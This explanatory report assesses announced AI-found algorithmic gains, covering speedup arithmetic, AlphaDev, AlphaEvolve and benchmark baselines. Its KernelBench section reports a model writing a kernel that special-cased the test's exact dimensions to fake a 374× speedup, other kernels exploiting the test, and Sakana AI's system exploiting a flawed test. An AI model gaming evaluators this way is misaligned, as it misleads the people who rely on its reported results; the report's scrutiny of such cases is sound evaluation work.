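# Assessing the practical significance of AI-discovered algorithmic improvements

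## What counts as an AI-discovered improvement and as practical significance

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list or multiplying two numbers. One problem usually has many algorithms, and each can be written as many programs, which differ in how much time, memory and energy they use. Programmers and mathematicians have looked for more efficient algorithms and programs since the first computers. AI systems now do part of this work, and the companies behind them announce the results as percentages, multiples or broken records. These results range from code that runs in data centres today to theorems about inputs larger than any computer could store.

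### How AI systems find algorithms

Most systems that improve working code run the same loop. A person supplies a working program, which may be crude, and an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate, checks its output and returns a score. A large language model receives some earlier candidates with their scores and proposes a change. The evaluator scores the changed program, and if the score is good, the system adds it to a database used for later prompts. After many rounds, the person takes the best program. This is usually called code evolution because the model varies the programs and the evaluator selects among them.

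The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It uses a fast model to generate many ideas and a stronger one to add an occasional better idea. Its evaluator can test in stages, so that a broken program fails a small test before it uses up hours of computing on a large one. Its database keeps a variety of programs besides the current best ones, because a search that edits only the best program tends to get stuck. When the team switched off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got clearly worse on both problems they tried. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code using thousands of model outputs, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, could change only one function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of outputs. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud product, as its engineer Tamulevičius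 announced. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a survey that lists over 180 papers on AI-driven algorithm discovery.

The loop works only where a machine can grade the results, which is why so many of them are in mathematics and computing. It selects for whatever the evaluator measures, and a better score does not show where the improvement came from. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 recorded runs of four such systems and lists four possible sources: new algorithmic structure, retuning of an existing strategy, recombination of ideas already in the model, and overfitting to the evaluator. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type of edit.

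Other recent results are justified by proofs. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of manuscripts in which a model had worked out new theorems and algorithms as mathematical arguments. A computer has verified some of these proofs line by line. A proof can establish how an algorithm behaves on all sufficiently large inputs without showing how many seconds it takes on a real input.

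"AI-discovered" is therefore best taken to mean only that an AI system produced the winning program or proof. The label doesn't indicate how new the idea is or how much the people around the system contributed.

### Why the cost of AI depends on a few operations

Many of the announced gains concern the computing that AI itself uses. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which combines the rows of one table of numbers with the columns of another. The method taught in school takes about 69 billion multiplications for two tables of 4,096 rows and columns, and a large model multiplies matrices constantly, both in training and in answering users. This work runs on GPUs, chips that do many arithmetic operations at once, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs.

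A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on such a chip. Two kernels can compute the same thing at very different speeds, because a chip can sit idle while it waits for data. Engineers therefore cut a large multiplication into blocks, or tiles, to balance computation against the movement of data. The best tile size depends on the chip, its memory and the shape of the matrices, and finding it by hand is slow. The same few kernels run repeatedly on thousands of chips, so even a small improvement can save money.

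### Speedup and time saved

The basic measure is the speedup, the old running time divided by the new one:

s = t_old / t_new

The share of time saved follows from it:

r = 1 − 1/s

A percentage speedup is larger than the percentage of time it saves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives a 23% speedup for one kernel. If that means 1.23×, the kernel takes 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, less time. Saving 23% of the time would require a speedup of 1.30×. Large multiples can also make the time saved look larger than it is, since going from 1× to 10× saves 90% of the original time, but going from 10× to 100× saves only nine percentage points more.

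*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports raw times. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The time for one core step, the bootstrap, fell from 10 milliseconds to 4, a speedup of s = 2.5 and a time reduction of r = 60%. Raw times also let readers check reported speedups. For the main component of the bootstrap, the paper lists a fall from 9.4 to 3.5 milliseconds and a speedup of 2.85×, but dividing the two times gives 2.69×.

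### Asymptotic notation

Theorists usually measure an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the input size n, rather than by its running time in milliseconds. An algorithm takes O(g(n)) steps if there are constants c and n₀ such that it never needs more than c·g(n) steps once n is at least n₀. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes O(n²) steps, so doubling the digits roughly quadruples the work. If a method takes O(n log n) steps, the work grows only a little faster than n. Saying that an algorithm takes o(g(n)) steps, with a small o, is a stronger claim. It means that the number of steps divided by g(n) approaches zero as n grows.

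The notation deliberately leaves out c and n₀ because they depend on the machine and the details of the program, but they also determine whether the algorithm is worth using. Suppose one method needs n² steps and another needs 100·n·log₂ n. The second has the better bound, but it takes fewer steps only when n exceeds about 1,000. If the constant were one million, it would take fewer steps only when n exceeds about 25 million. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" when its break-even point is larger than any input that could occur in practice.

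In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) recounts with some exasperation how the field came to rank algorithms by how fast their step counts grow. In 1965 Jack Edmonds had a new method for pairing up the points of a network. He called it "good" because its steps grew only as n⁴, where n is the number of points, while the number of possible pairings to list grew exponentially. Later theorists hardened this into a rule that polynomial growth is good and exponential growth is bad, which makes even an algorithm with n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps good. Edmonds had warned against such rigidity, pointing out that many of the best algorithmic ideas of the day would suffer under it.

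Better bounds are sometimes useful in practice. The multiplication method of Schönhage and Strassen began as a better bound, and *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019), a post on the blog of Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, who coined the word "galactic", notes that the method is used heavily in GMP, a standard software library for large numbers.

### Five kinds of gain

The improvements that AI systems have found fall into five kinds.

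- A better asymptotic bound. In a manuscript of November 2026, OpenAI gives n to the power 9/4 as the rate at which the cost of multiplying two n × n matrices must grow, where the school method grows as n³; a computer has checked part of the proof. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, sets out the result, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives a version for specialists.
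- A lower operation count at a fixed size. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method of 1969 needs.
- A faster kernel or library routine. The encryption step that went from 10 to 4 milliseconds belongs here, as do the short sorting routines that DeepMind's AlphaDev found in 2023.
- A better heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb that makes a reasonable choice quickly without guaranteeing the best one. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for Google's data centres that sends each job to a machine where it would take up small and similar shares of the free processor time and free memory.
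- A better training method. Lion, a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training, came out of an automated search over programs at Google.

One kind of improvement can produce another. AlphaEvolve improved a plain optimization program, which then found the 48-multiplication scheme, instead of editing a multiplication scheme directly. It replaced the program's update rule, added random noise, and added a penalty that pushed the answers towards whole and half numbers. Novikov and colleagues count 15 successive changes. Similarly, a better heuristic for choosing tile sizes produces a faster kernel.

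The kinds of improvement still need separate treatment because each leaves a different gap between the announced result and a real saving. A bound doesn't measure running time. An operation count ignores the movement of data, and a kernel is only one part of a larger job. A heuristic fits the workload it was developed on. The measured gains from training methods are known to depend heavily on how carefully the baseline was tuned.

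### Practical and scientific significance

The practical significance of an improvement is what it saves or makes possible in real use. It may save time, energy, chips, money or engineers' hours, or make possible something that was previously out of reach or too expensive to be worth doing. Scientific significance is how much a result changes what people know, for example by settling an open question, overturning a belief or introducing a technique.

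A result can matter a great deal in theory and very little in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Its running time grows more slowly than exponentially, and many theorists greeted it as a landmark. But Recht pointed out that for inputs below a threshold far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, the algorithm simply tries every possibility, which is the method Edmonds was trying to improve on in 1965. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the very slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, "amazing" but of no practical value for now. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considered the very slightly faster method for multiplying integers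 an enormous advance whatever its numerical size. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, judges that most of the recent AI-found algorithms, though not all, look galactic, meaning that they are faster only on inputs too large to arise in practice.

In the encryption work, by contrast, Gorantala and colleagues wrote prompts that steered the search towards better use of the chip and away from new algorithms. The largest single gain, from about 6.3 to 3.5 milliseconds, came from deleting a conversion between number formats that the calculation did not need. The change has little theoretical interest, but it would be useful to someone who runs encrypted computations on these chips.

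The value of the improvement depends on how much it is used. The search ran on 100 chips for up to 24 hours, or 2,400 chip-hours, and each bootstrap afterwards saves 6 milliseconds on one chip. If the search took the full 24 hours, it would take about 1.4 billion bootstraps to save as much chip time as the search used, not counting the language model. A small research group may never run that many. A large service that runs the step for almost every logical operation in every encrypted program could reach that number quickly. It is harder to argue that the improvement makes new things possible. This type of encryption requires between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much computation as working with unencrypted data, and a factor of 2.5 closes little of that gap by itself.

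Some results have practical effects although nobody runs them. In November 2026 an AI system at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems that underlie some of the newest encryption. Organizations had been adopting this encryption because quantum computers were not supposed to be able to break it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reports that the constant factors in the algorithm's running time appear bad enough to make it impractical even on a large working quantum computer. The algorithm therefore has no use as a program today, but people choose encryption to last for decades, and if the result leads them to choose differently, the change will cost money and may prevent harm.

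Practical significance can also change over time. In 1960, Robert Gallager devised a family of error-correcting codes that were too demanding for the hardware of the day, and engineers largely ignored them. Researchers rediscovered the codes in 1996, and many devices now use them. Any judgment of a new algorithm applies to the machines and workloads of its time, so it is safest to add Cook's "for now" when saying that an algorithm has "no practical value".

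Anyone who wants to know what an announced gain is worth in use can ask these questions, in this order:

1. What exactly does the number say?
2. How good was the method it beat?
3. Were the tests of speed and correctness sound?
4. Do fewer operations mean less time on a real machine?
5. How much of the whole job does the improved part account for?
6. Does the gain hold on other hardware and other workloads?
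7. Would ordinary tuning or engineering have found it?
8. How much of the credit belongs to the search, and how much to the people who set it up?
9. Can anyone outside the company check it?
10. Does anyone use it, and do they go on using it?
11. How does it compare with the progress people make anyway?

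## Reading the announced number

An announcement usually reduces a table of measurements to one figure. Before asking whether the measurements were sound, a reader has to find out which of them the figure came from, and that often takes only the paper's appendix and some division. DeepMind's AlphaDev is a good first case because its timings are public, outsiders have had years to examine them, and DeepMind's own wording was fairly careful.

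### AlphaDev's 70% and 1.7%

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that looked for faster ways to sort very short lists by playing a single-player game. Each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic processor command such as copying a value or comparing two. The system then runs the unfinished program on test lists and compares the output with the correct order. The reward depends on correctness and speed, sometimes using the program's length as a proxy for speed. A neural network, trained much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess and Go, guides the search for good moves.

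AlphaDev's shortest programs for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers had 17, 28 and 42 instructions, compared with 18, 28 and 46 for the best human programs. The team translated AlphaDev's routines into C++, and the LLVM project accepted them into its standard library, where the general sorting function calls them when sorting longer lists.

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) described the library as up to 70% faster for shorter sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. The supplement to the paper contains the timings. These are for 32-bit whole numbers in random order on an Intel chip, in nanoseconds per number:

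| Length of list | Old time | New time | Saving | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 4.81 | −70.9% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | −9.1% |
| 256 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | −4.1% |
| 16,384 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 0.9 | −1.9% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 0.6 | −1.0% |

The top row shows that "70% faster" meant 70% less time, which is a speedup of 6.79/1.98, or about 3.4×. Reading the phrase as 1.7× would imply a time saving of only 41%. Nature's *DeepMind AI creates algorithms that sort data faster than those built by people* (2023) put the gain at up to three times as fast, which sounds much bigger than 70% faster but is roughly the same result. For small gains the two readings are nearly the same, since 1.7% less time is a speedup of 1.017×.

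The words "per number" above the table are an inference. Mankowitz and colleagues label the column as the running time of the sort, but a 4 GHz processor completes only about 245 clock cycles in 61.4 nanoseconds, far too few to sort 262,144 numbers. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, nevertheless gives 60.8 nanoseconds as the time for the whole list. Sorting the whole list takes about 16 milliseconds, and the new routines save about 0.16 milliseconds.

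The gain shrinks on longer lists because the short routines account for a smaller share of the work. To sort a long list, the library picks one element, moves smaller numbers to one side of it and larger numbers to the other, and repeats this on each part until the parts are short. Every round handles every number, and doubling the list adds about one round. The work per number therefore grows with the length of the list, while the short routines still save roughly one nanosecond per number.

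The sharp drop between 5 and 16 numbers has another cause. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Marco Gelmi (2022) explained to the library's reviewers that the library sorts lists of 6 to 30 numbers with a simple method called insertion sort, which calls the three-number routine only once. Most of a 16-number sort therefore still runs old code. An outside test, *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), found a similar pattern in a separate quicksort program. On random lists, adding AlphaDev's routines for three to five numbers made a negligible difference at every length tested. A version with routines for three to eight numbers reached a speedup of about 1.25× at 10,000 elements, but its advantage shrank on longer lists.

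Mankowitz and colleagues timed three types of number on three chips, which gives nine results for the longest list. They range from 2.78% less time to 1.22% more, and their simple average is a saving of about 1%. The announced 1.7% matches the second-best of the nine, for 32-bit whole numbers on an ARM chip. The announcement wasn't inflated across the board, though, because its "up to 70%" is lower than the best result, a saving of 78.6% for five floating-point numbers on an AMD chip.

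The 70% also needs a stated baseline. Axios' *AI speeds computer code building blocks* (2023) attributes the gain to AlphaDev using 42 or 43 instructions where human code used 46. That shortens the program by at most 9%, so something else must account for most of the gain. The article mixes two baselines. The 46-instruction program was the best human code without branches, which are points where the processor has to predict what to run next and loses time when the prediction is wrong. The 70% is relative to the library's old routine, which took 6.79 nanoseconds and did have branches, and these are hard to predict when the input is random numbers.

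AlphaDev found no program for sorting four numbers shorter than the human one of 28 instructions, yet the library's time for four numbers fell by 64%. Almost all of that must have come from switching to branchless code, which people already knew how to write. One of the library's reviewers concluded that the improvements basically came from that switch. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit a new trick that saves an instruction. In their tests on lists of *up to* three, four or five numbers, AlphaDev's programs took 4% to 6% less time than strong human programs.

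### Wordings that inflate

"Up to" gives only the best result in a set. Announcing results this way is a much older habit than AI. In the same year as Gelmi's submission, *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) offered LLVM a human-written change with "up to 50% better performance". On 262,144 random numbers, the time per number fell by 52%, from 62.6 to 30.1 nanoseconds. On a list already in order, it rose by 45%, from 0.93 to 1.35 nanoseconds. Although the percentages are similar, the 32.5 nanoseconds saved per number in the first case far exceed the 0.42 lost in the second.

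People also tend to drop qualifiers when they repeat someone else's claim. The Naked Scientists' headline, *AI writes code that runs 70% faster than ours*, leaves out both the "up to" and the fact that the gain was for short lists. DeepMind's announcement gave a 30% gain for a hashing function, which turns data into a short code for quick lookup, but only on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. A QuantNet forum thread, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, reported this as "30% faster hashing!"

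Percentage changes in a percentage can also mislead. If a model's accuracy was 80%, "5% more accurate" can mean 84% or 85%, depending on whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points. Even unambiguous wording can make the same gain look larger or smaller. An increase from 90% to 95% accuracy can be described as a gain of five percentage points, a relative gain of 5.6%, or half as many errors.

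Announcements sometimes present simulated savings as if they came from deployment. A team measures a saving on test cases, multiplies it by a year's volume and writes that the system "saves" that much per year. The projection may be reasonable, but it assumes that the test cases resemble the year's work and that people will use the new method every time. Verb tenses and phrases such as "at full scale" are useful warning signs.

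### Averages of speedups

An average speedup can hide an overall slowdown. Suppose two jobs each take 100 seconds, and a new program does the first in 50 seconds and the second in 200. The speedups are 2× and 0.5×. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25×, and their geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1.0×. But the total time has risen from 200 seconds to 250, a speedup of 0.8×. All three figures are calculated correctly, but only the last describes the total time the user waits.

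For total time, the right average is the weighted harmonic mean. If job i took a share wᵢ of the old time and speeds up by sᵢ, then

s_total = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that speed up whole applications, expresses the same quantity as 1/(1 − r̄), where r̄ is the weighted average share of time saved. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the same pair of ratios, 2× and 0.5×, to show another defect of the arithmetic mean. If the new program becomes the baseline, the mean is still 1.25×, so by this measure each program is 25% faster than the other.

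The geometric mean avoids that contradiction, and *KernelGenBench* (2026) therefore uses it. However, a few very large speedups can still hide bad results. *GSO* (2025), another benchmark for AI-written optimizations, gives the example of speedups of 0.1× and 1,000×, which have a geometric mean of 10× even though one of the two tests now takes ten times as long. Their harmonic mean is about 0.2×. A faulty measurement can distort the mean as much as a real outlier. The company Sakana AI had to retract some very large speedups after its system exploited a flaw in the test.

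Even without errors, the average can be far from the typical case. *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a geometric mean speedup of 4.35× for 37 kernels, but the median was 2.73×. Speedups were above 5× for thirteen kernels and at most 2× for fifteen. The choice of average can also change which model ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench*, Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13×, while GPT-6 Astra leads on average time saved.

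The average speedup also depends on how a benchmark scores failures. *Accelerate Bench* counts a wrong or slower program as 1×, on the sensible assumption that a user would keep the old one. *KernelGenBench* averages only over kernels that pass its correctness check. A system that solves a few easy cases can therefore have a higher mean than one that solves nearly every case, so the mean is hard to interpret without the pass rate.

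The right mean depends on the purpose. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, recommends the geometric mean for benchmark suites, where a relative gain on any test counts the same, and the harmonic mean for speedups when total time matters. Nematallah also found that most of the work presented at MICRO 2023, a computer architecture conference, did not state which summary it used. For judging practical significance, total time on a realistic mix of jobs is nearly always the best figure, and a list of individual results is next best.

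### DeepMind's 2026 claims for AlphaEvolve

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a review of AlphaEvolve's first year that reports about twenty results in a few pages. Four of these results show how much the supporting detail varies.

| Claim | Baseline | Metric | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner: write amplification down 20% | Earlier rules, no absolute figure | Defined | Google's database; extent of use missing |
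| Klarna: training speed doubled | Missing | Ambiguous | One large model; hardware missing |
| Power flow: feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Same model before the change | Clear | Test cases missing |
| FM Logistic: routing 10.4% better | Previous, heavily optimized solution | "Efficiency", undefined | Missing, but available elsewhere |

Spanner is Google's large distributed database. Its write amplification is the amount of data it writes to storage divided by the amount in the original request. The ratio is above 1 because the database rewrites old files as it reorganizes them. A 20% reduction would lower a ratio of 10 to 8. This is a well-defined gain in a real system, but it is not a 20% gain in speed or cost, and the review doesn't convert it into either.

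The power-flow result has the best numbers of the four because the review gives both endpoints. The problem is to decide how much each power station should generate while keeping the grid within its physical limits, and a feasible solution is one that respects those limits. The team's own network found feasible solutions 14% of the time before the improvement and 88% after it. Readers can use those two figures to check any rewording of the claim, such as 74 percentage points more successes, 6.3 times as many, or 86% fewer failures. Since the baseline was the team's own network, the result doesn't show that the network is now better than the conventional solvers grid operators use. It also doesn't show that any operator has adopted it.

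The claim that training speed doubled at Klarna, a payments company, is the hardest to use. It could mean processing twice as much data per hour or reaching the same quality in half the time. Doubling the speed of a carefully tuned program would be impressive, but if nobody had optimized the program before, it might take an engineer only a few days. The review also reports that model quality improved, but not how it was measured or by how much it improved.

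The 15,000 kilometres that DeepMind says FM Logistic saves annually are distances workers cover while collecting goods inside a warehouse, though the mention of a travelling-salesman problem could easily make a reader think of lorries. Trans.INFO's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve 'global first'* places the gain at one site in Poland, after deployment, and describes it as a cut in distance, so "efficiency" in the claim refers to distance. If the percentage and the 15,000 kilometres cover the same work, the workers' yearly total before the change was about 144,000 kilometres. Tamulevičius, writing for Google Cloud, attaches the 15,000 kilometres to "full operational scale", which sounds more like a projection than a year's measured total. The saving is believable and useful, but it applies to only one warehouse.

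Some of the other entries are less specific. Substrate, a chipmaking company, obtained a "multi-fold" increase in speed, which could mean 2× or 20×. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reports a speedup of roughly 4× in both training and using its models, but gives no baseline. These claims may all be true, and a short review cannot include every detail, but the power-flow and warehouse figures are much more useful for estimating a saving than the Klarna one.

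### Publicity and expert judgement

The 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's scheme are multiplications of complex numbers. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University who disclaims expertise in this area, points out that the scheme uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain none, and that multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. Davis puts the count for real matrices somewhere between 50 and 144, so the scheme saves nothing over Strassen's 49.

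Davis found that another denominator was missing, because the team had described the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known answer but not the 37 or more on which it didn't, nor how many attempts and how much human time the successes took. Davis also harshly criticized a Nature news headline for calling the system "general-purpose" when it works on a narrow range of problems. Yet the same notes open by praising the breadth of the mathematical problems and the savings in Google's own computing, though they concede that too little information was available to judge those savings.

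AlphaDev's results drew similar corrections. Mankowitz and colleagues had written that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents one with 14 instructions and another, without branches, with 15. The original claim may hold for the subset of processor instructions that AlphaDev used, but its wording covered every program. Neri's plain C++ version, which compiles to 18 instructions, was also 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine Tunney, 2023) reports that a small sorting function ran 7% faster without AlphaDev's routines than with them.

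But Tunney also said DeepMind deserved the attention it received, and admired the discovery that an instruction thought necessary for decades did nothing. Experts can find the public too dismissive as well as too excited. One reader in the QuantNet thread dismissed the result with "Sorting is old hat". Peter Sanders, who designs efficient algorithms at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, disagreed with that attitude in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google DeepMind's game-playing AI just found another way to make code faster* (2023). He called the work "an interesting new approach" and pointed out that sorting is still among the most widely used routines in computing. Harvey's defence of a tiny gain in integer multiplication is a similar case from theory.

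Sceptical experts can overstate their case too. Davis wrote in June 2025 that there was "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would be useful for science outside mathematics. Within a year, Novikov and colleagues reported that a DNA-sequencing model made 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and a senior director at PacBio, which makes the sequencing instruments, called the improvement in accuracy meaningful. This is evidence of AlphaEvolve's use in biology, although the endorsement appears in DeepMind's own publicity and the 30% needs the same scrutiny as every other percentage here.

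## Checking the strength of the baseline

A slow baseline produces a large speedup even if the new program is nothing special. Splitting the reported speedup into two factors makes this visible:

t_reported / t_new = (t_reported / t_tuned) × (t_tuned / t_new)

Here t_reported is the baseline's time in the announcement, t_tuned is the same method's time when it is well tuned, and t_new is the new program's time. If these are 30, 12 and 10 seconds, the reported 3× speedup is the product of a 2.5× speedup available from tuning the old method and a 1.2× speedup from the new program. The second factor can be smaller than 1, which means the new program is slower than the tuned baseline.

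The problem is much older than AI-written code. By 2010, many studies had claimed that GPUs ran certain programs between 10 and 1,000 times as fast as CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. That year Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, optimized a set of such programs for both kinds of chip and found that an Nvidia GPU was on average only 2.5 times as fast as an Intel CPU. They all worked at Intel, which sells CPUs, and their comparison was soon criticized too. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, objected that they had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU. An Nvidia spokesman, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*, complained that it was unclear which programs Intel had run and how it had compared them. Lee, Kim and colleagues were right to optimize the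 programs for both chips, but a corrected comparison needs as much scrutiny as the original.

### What a fair baseline needs

The right baseline for judging practical significance is whatever a competent user would run if the new method didn't exist. Four rules cover most cases.

- Use the current release. Software libraries get faster over time, and a comparison with an old version credits the new program with other people's improvements.
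- Switch on the hardware features that users have, and let both sides compute to the same accuracy.
- Spend equal effort on tuning. Settings that suit one method may handicap another, so each needs its own search. If the new program is the best of several thousand candidates, one run of the old program with default settings is a poor opponent.
- Compare finished runs. This matters mostly for training methods, because the one that leads halfway through often isn't the one that leads at the end.

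These rules are uncontroversial, but researchers often break them without noticing. Two recent re-examinations, one of AI-written kernels and one of training methods, show how much of a gain can disappear when someone applies the rules.

### A missing line in KernelBench

KernelBench is a widely used test of whether language models can write fast GPU kernels. Each of its 250 problems is a short program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the model has to write a kernel that computes the same thing faster. The problems cover 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 whole networks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, re-examined the test with seven models. Each model gave five answers to every problem, and the fastest correct one counted. All the kernels ran on Nvidia's H200 chip.

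An H200 has general-purpose cores and also Tensor Cores, which only multiply small blocks of matrices but do so very quickly. PyTorch multiplies matrices of ordinary 32-bit numbers on the Tensor Cores only if the programmer enables a mode called TF32, which keeps fewer digits of each number. This takes one line of code, and large multiplications can then run up to eight times as fast. The original KernelBench baseline lacked that line, so a generated kernel could beat PyTorch by a wide margin just by using TF32. Such a kernel is faster for someone who has never enabled TF32, but that person could get the same gain by adding the line. Some scientific calculations need the extra digits, and for those plain 32-bit arithmetic is the right baseline, provided the new kernel keeps the digits too.

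Zhang and colleagues made a second change, to the correctness test. The original test fed each kernel random numbers between 0 and 1. The new one also multiplies those numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and a kernel has to give the right answer on all four sets. They had found that models were writing kernels that worked only on the original numbers. The clearest case is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The original inputs had no negative numbers, so the correct output was the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the exact dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returns it unchanged. This scored a speedup of 374×, the highest in the whole benchmark. The program ran a real ReLU kernel for any other dimensions, so the shortcut was exposed by multiplying the inputs by −1 and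 would not have been caught by varying only their size.

Some kernels failed the new tests for reasons other than cheating. One used a shortcut formula for the variance that is accurate enough on small numbers but produced errors of up to 0.24 when the inputs were three times as large. The tests also missed some cheating. Two language models reviewed the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and the researchers checked the kernels that both models had flagged. They found four more that exploited the test.

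GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models both before and after the corrections, but its geometric mean speedup fell below 1:

| Problems | Original test | After one correction | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37× | 1.17× (new correctness tests) | 0.90× |
| Chains of operations | 1.67× | 0.88× (TF32) | 0.85× |
| All problems | 1.43× | not reported | 0.88× |

At 0.88×, the generated kernels take about 14% longer than PyTorch. The original 1.67× speedup for the chains is the product of the two factors from the start of this section, which here are 1.90× from PyTorch's use of TF32 and 0.88× from the generated kernels.

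The two corrections mostly affect different problems. The TF32 setting alone changed the result on 21.2% of problems, the correctness tests alone on 11.6%, and both on 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as affected by the tests if any of the seven models had a kernel that passed the old test and failed the new one. That includes unintentional numerical errors, so the 11.6% is not a rate of cheating. Of the 29 problems that make up the 11.6%, 26 are single operations, which are the easiest to fake. TF32 matters most for the chains, where matrix multiplication takes up much of the time.

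### How far to trust the corrected figure

The 0.88× figure is much better than the 1.43×, but there are several reasons not to treat it as the true value of AI-written kernels.

The average includes kernels that a user would throw away. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, so someone who used its kernels there and PyTorch everywhere else would do better than with PyTorch alone.

The correction may also have gone too far on some problems. One chain multiplies two matrices and then applies four short steps. GPT-5.5 merged the four steps into one kernel, and its program scored 0.21×. The researchers estimate that PyTorch needs about 0.8 milliseconds for the multiplication and 0.15 for the other steps, so the generated program took around 4.5 milliseconds. Merging four short steps is unlikely to have added that much time. More likely, the generated program did its multiplication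 in full 32-bit precision while PyTorch used TF32. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction penalizes models that leave the multiplication to Nvidia's library, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, adding the same line to the generated program would recover much of the loss, and part of the fall to 0.88× reflects the models' failure to enable TF32, which has little to do with how well they write kernels.

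A further experiment avoids this difficulty. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores without any special setting, so a forgotten setting cannot skew the comparison. GPT-5.5 then reached 1.63× on the chains and 1.12× on whole networks, although it solved fewer of them correctly. On the chain with the four quick steps, its score rose from 0.21× to 1.70×. Multiplication takes about half as long in BF16 as in TF32, so the data movement that a merged kernel avoids is a larger share of the total time. Developers commonly train large language models in a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit formats, as Ranganath (2026) notes in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of training methods, so the BF16 result is arguably a better guide to practice than the headline figure.

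The corrected baseline is still too weak in another respect. PyTorch normally runs each operation as a separate kernel, but it also has a compiler, torch.compile, that first analyzes the whole program and merges operations automatically. Zhang and colleagues left the compiler off, partly because it fails on some programs and partly because they wanted to repair the existing benchmark without replacing it. They expect that turning the compiler on would make the generated kernels look worse on the chains and whole networks.

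It could also shrink gains that look real. One of GPT-5.5's best legitimate results is an 8.5× speedup for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. GELU involves no matrix multiplication, so TF32 doesn't explain the speedup, which comes from doing in one pass what PyTorch does with seven separate kernels. torch.compile does this kind of merging automatically, so the advantage over compiled PyTorch is probably far smaller. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels, also compares against compiled PyTorch, and every model tested, including its own, generally scored lower in that comparison.

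A speedup over torch.compile is more impressive than one over uncompiled PyTorch. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of 2.08× to 20.77× over torch.compile on KernelBench problems, using a Baidu system that tests and revises its kernels over many rounds. But compiling a program and allowing TF32 are separate settings, and a reader needs to know both to judge the 20.77× figure.

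The most important limitation of *KernelBench-Verified* is that it gave the models of May 2026 a single attempt at each answer, with no chance to run the kernel, measure it and try again. Agents that iterate for hours have beaten kernels written by experts, and a later section compares their kernels with the ones companies run in production. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best that AI systems can do, though they still strongly support the finding that one missing line in a baseline can cause a loss to be published as a gain.

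### Lion and the settings of its rival

With kernels, the weak baseline was a single switch. With training methods it is usually a set of numbers that nobody adjusted carefully enough.

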